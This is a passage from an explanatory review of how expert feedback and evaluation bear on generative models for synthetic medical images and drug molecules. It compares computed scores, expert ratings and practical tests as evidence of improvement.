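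The classifier's counts are also doubtful. On real images, it wrongly labelled 24% of eyes without advanced disease as having it. At that rate, it should have flagged about 240 of 1,000 images even if none showed advanced disease, but it flagged none for the first version. Its accuracy on real images evidently didn't carry over to synthetic ones.

This does offer some evidence for the optometrist's value. At the rate the optometrist found acceptable advanced cases in the first version, the classifier's sample should have contained about 23, and the classifier missed them all. A team that relied on its verdicts might have had nothing to add to the training data. But the researchers didn't train a version on images picked by the classifier or a non-expert, so the size of the optometrist's advantage is unknown.

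Four trainee eye doctors later tried to tell real images from synthetic ones, and their combined verdicts were correct 66% of the time. But the researchers had already removed synthetic images that didn't show the right stage of disease, so the test didn't cover everything the generator produced.

### Better ratings, better tools and better results

Experts can prefer a generator's outputs even when those outputs are no more useful. In *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Schaudt, Späte and colleagues (2023) trained five generators of chest X-rays on only 1,082 images. A radiologist and the automated measures both rated images from an older type of generator well above those from newer diffusion models. The researchers then added synthetic images from each generator to the training data for five pneumonia classifiers. Classifiers trained with the higher-rated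 images did no better, and if anything did worse. Most combinations of generator and classifier brought no overall gain, though synthetic images did help with some of the rarer kinds of pneumonia.

Researchers can test whether synthetic data is useful without relying on opinions by training a model only on that data and testing the model on real data, as Sun and colleagues did with blood cells. Guitart (2026) points out in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* that there may be no real cases to test on if a generator is meant to fill a gap in the data, such as a rare form of a disease that the original patients didn't have. Expert judgement of plausibility may then be the best evidence available.

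A computed score is weaker evidence than an expert's rating or a practical test, because it may be inaccurate for the new outputs.

| Evidence of improvement | Studies of expert feedback that have it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A computed score | Sundin and colleagues, Nahal and colleagues, Suzuki and LaBarbera, Wang and colleagues on retinal images | Whether the score is right about the new outputs |
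| Experts' opinion of the outputs | Sun and colleagues on blood cells, the MAGIC study of skin images, one chemist's blind ranking in *FRAGMENTA* | Whether the outputs are more useful |
| Performance on a practical task with real data | Sun and colleagues, MAGIC | Whether patients or projects benefit |
| A real-world outcome | None | – |

The only support for Choung and colleagues' generated molecules is the researchers' own expert opinion. The synthetic skin and blood-cell images have the strongest support, because both experts' ratings and classifiers' performance improved. For clinical text, as with HealthBench, a high score doesn't show that patients benefit. The full title of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) describes a "decoupling" of algorithmic improvement from the quality of clinical decisions.

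The gap between scores and results affects the whole field of drug design. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that generative AI has yet to show clear and consistent value when drug projects use it to find new molecules. To test chemists' feedback directly, a laboratory could make molecules designed by two copies of a generator, one trained with the feedback and one without, and measure how many bind to the target. If 10% bind without the feedback and 30% with it, the laboratory would have to make and test about 60 molecules from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
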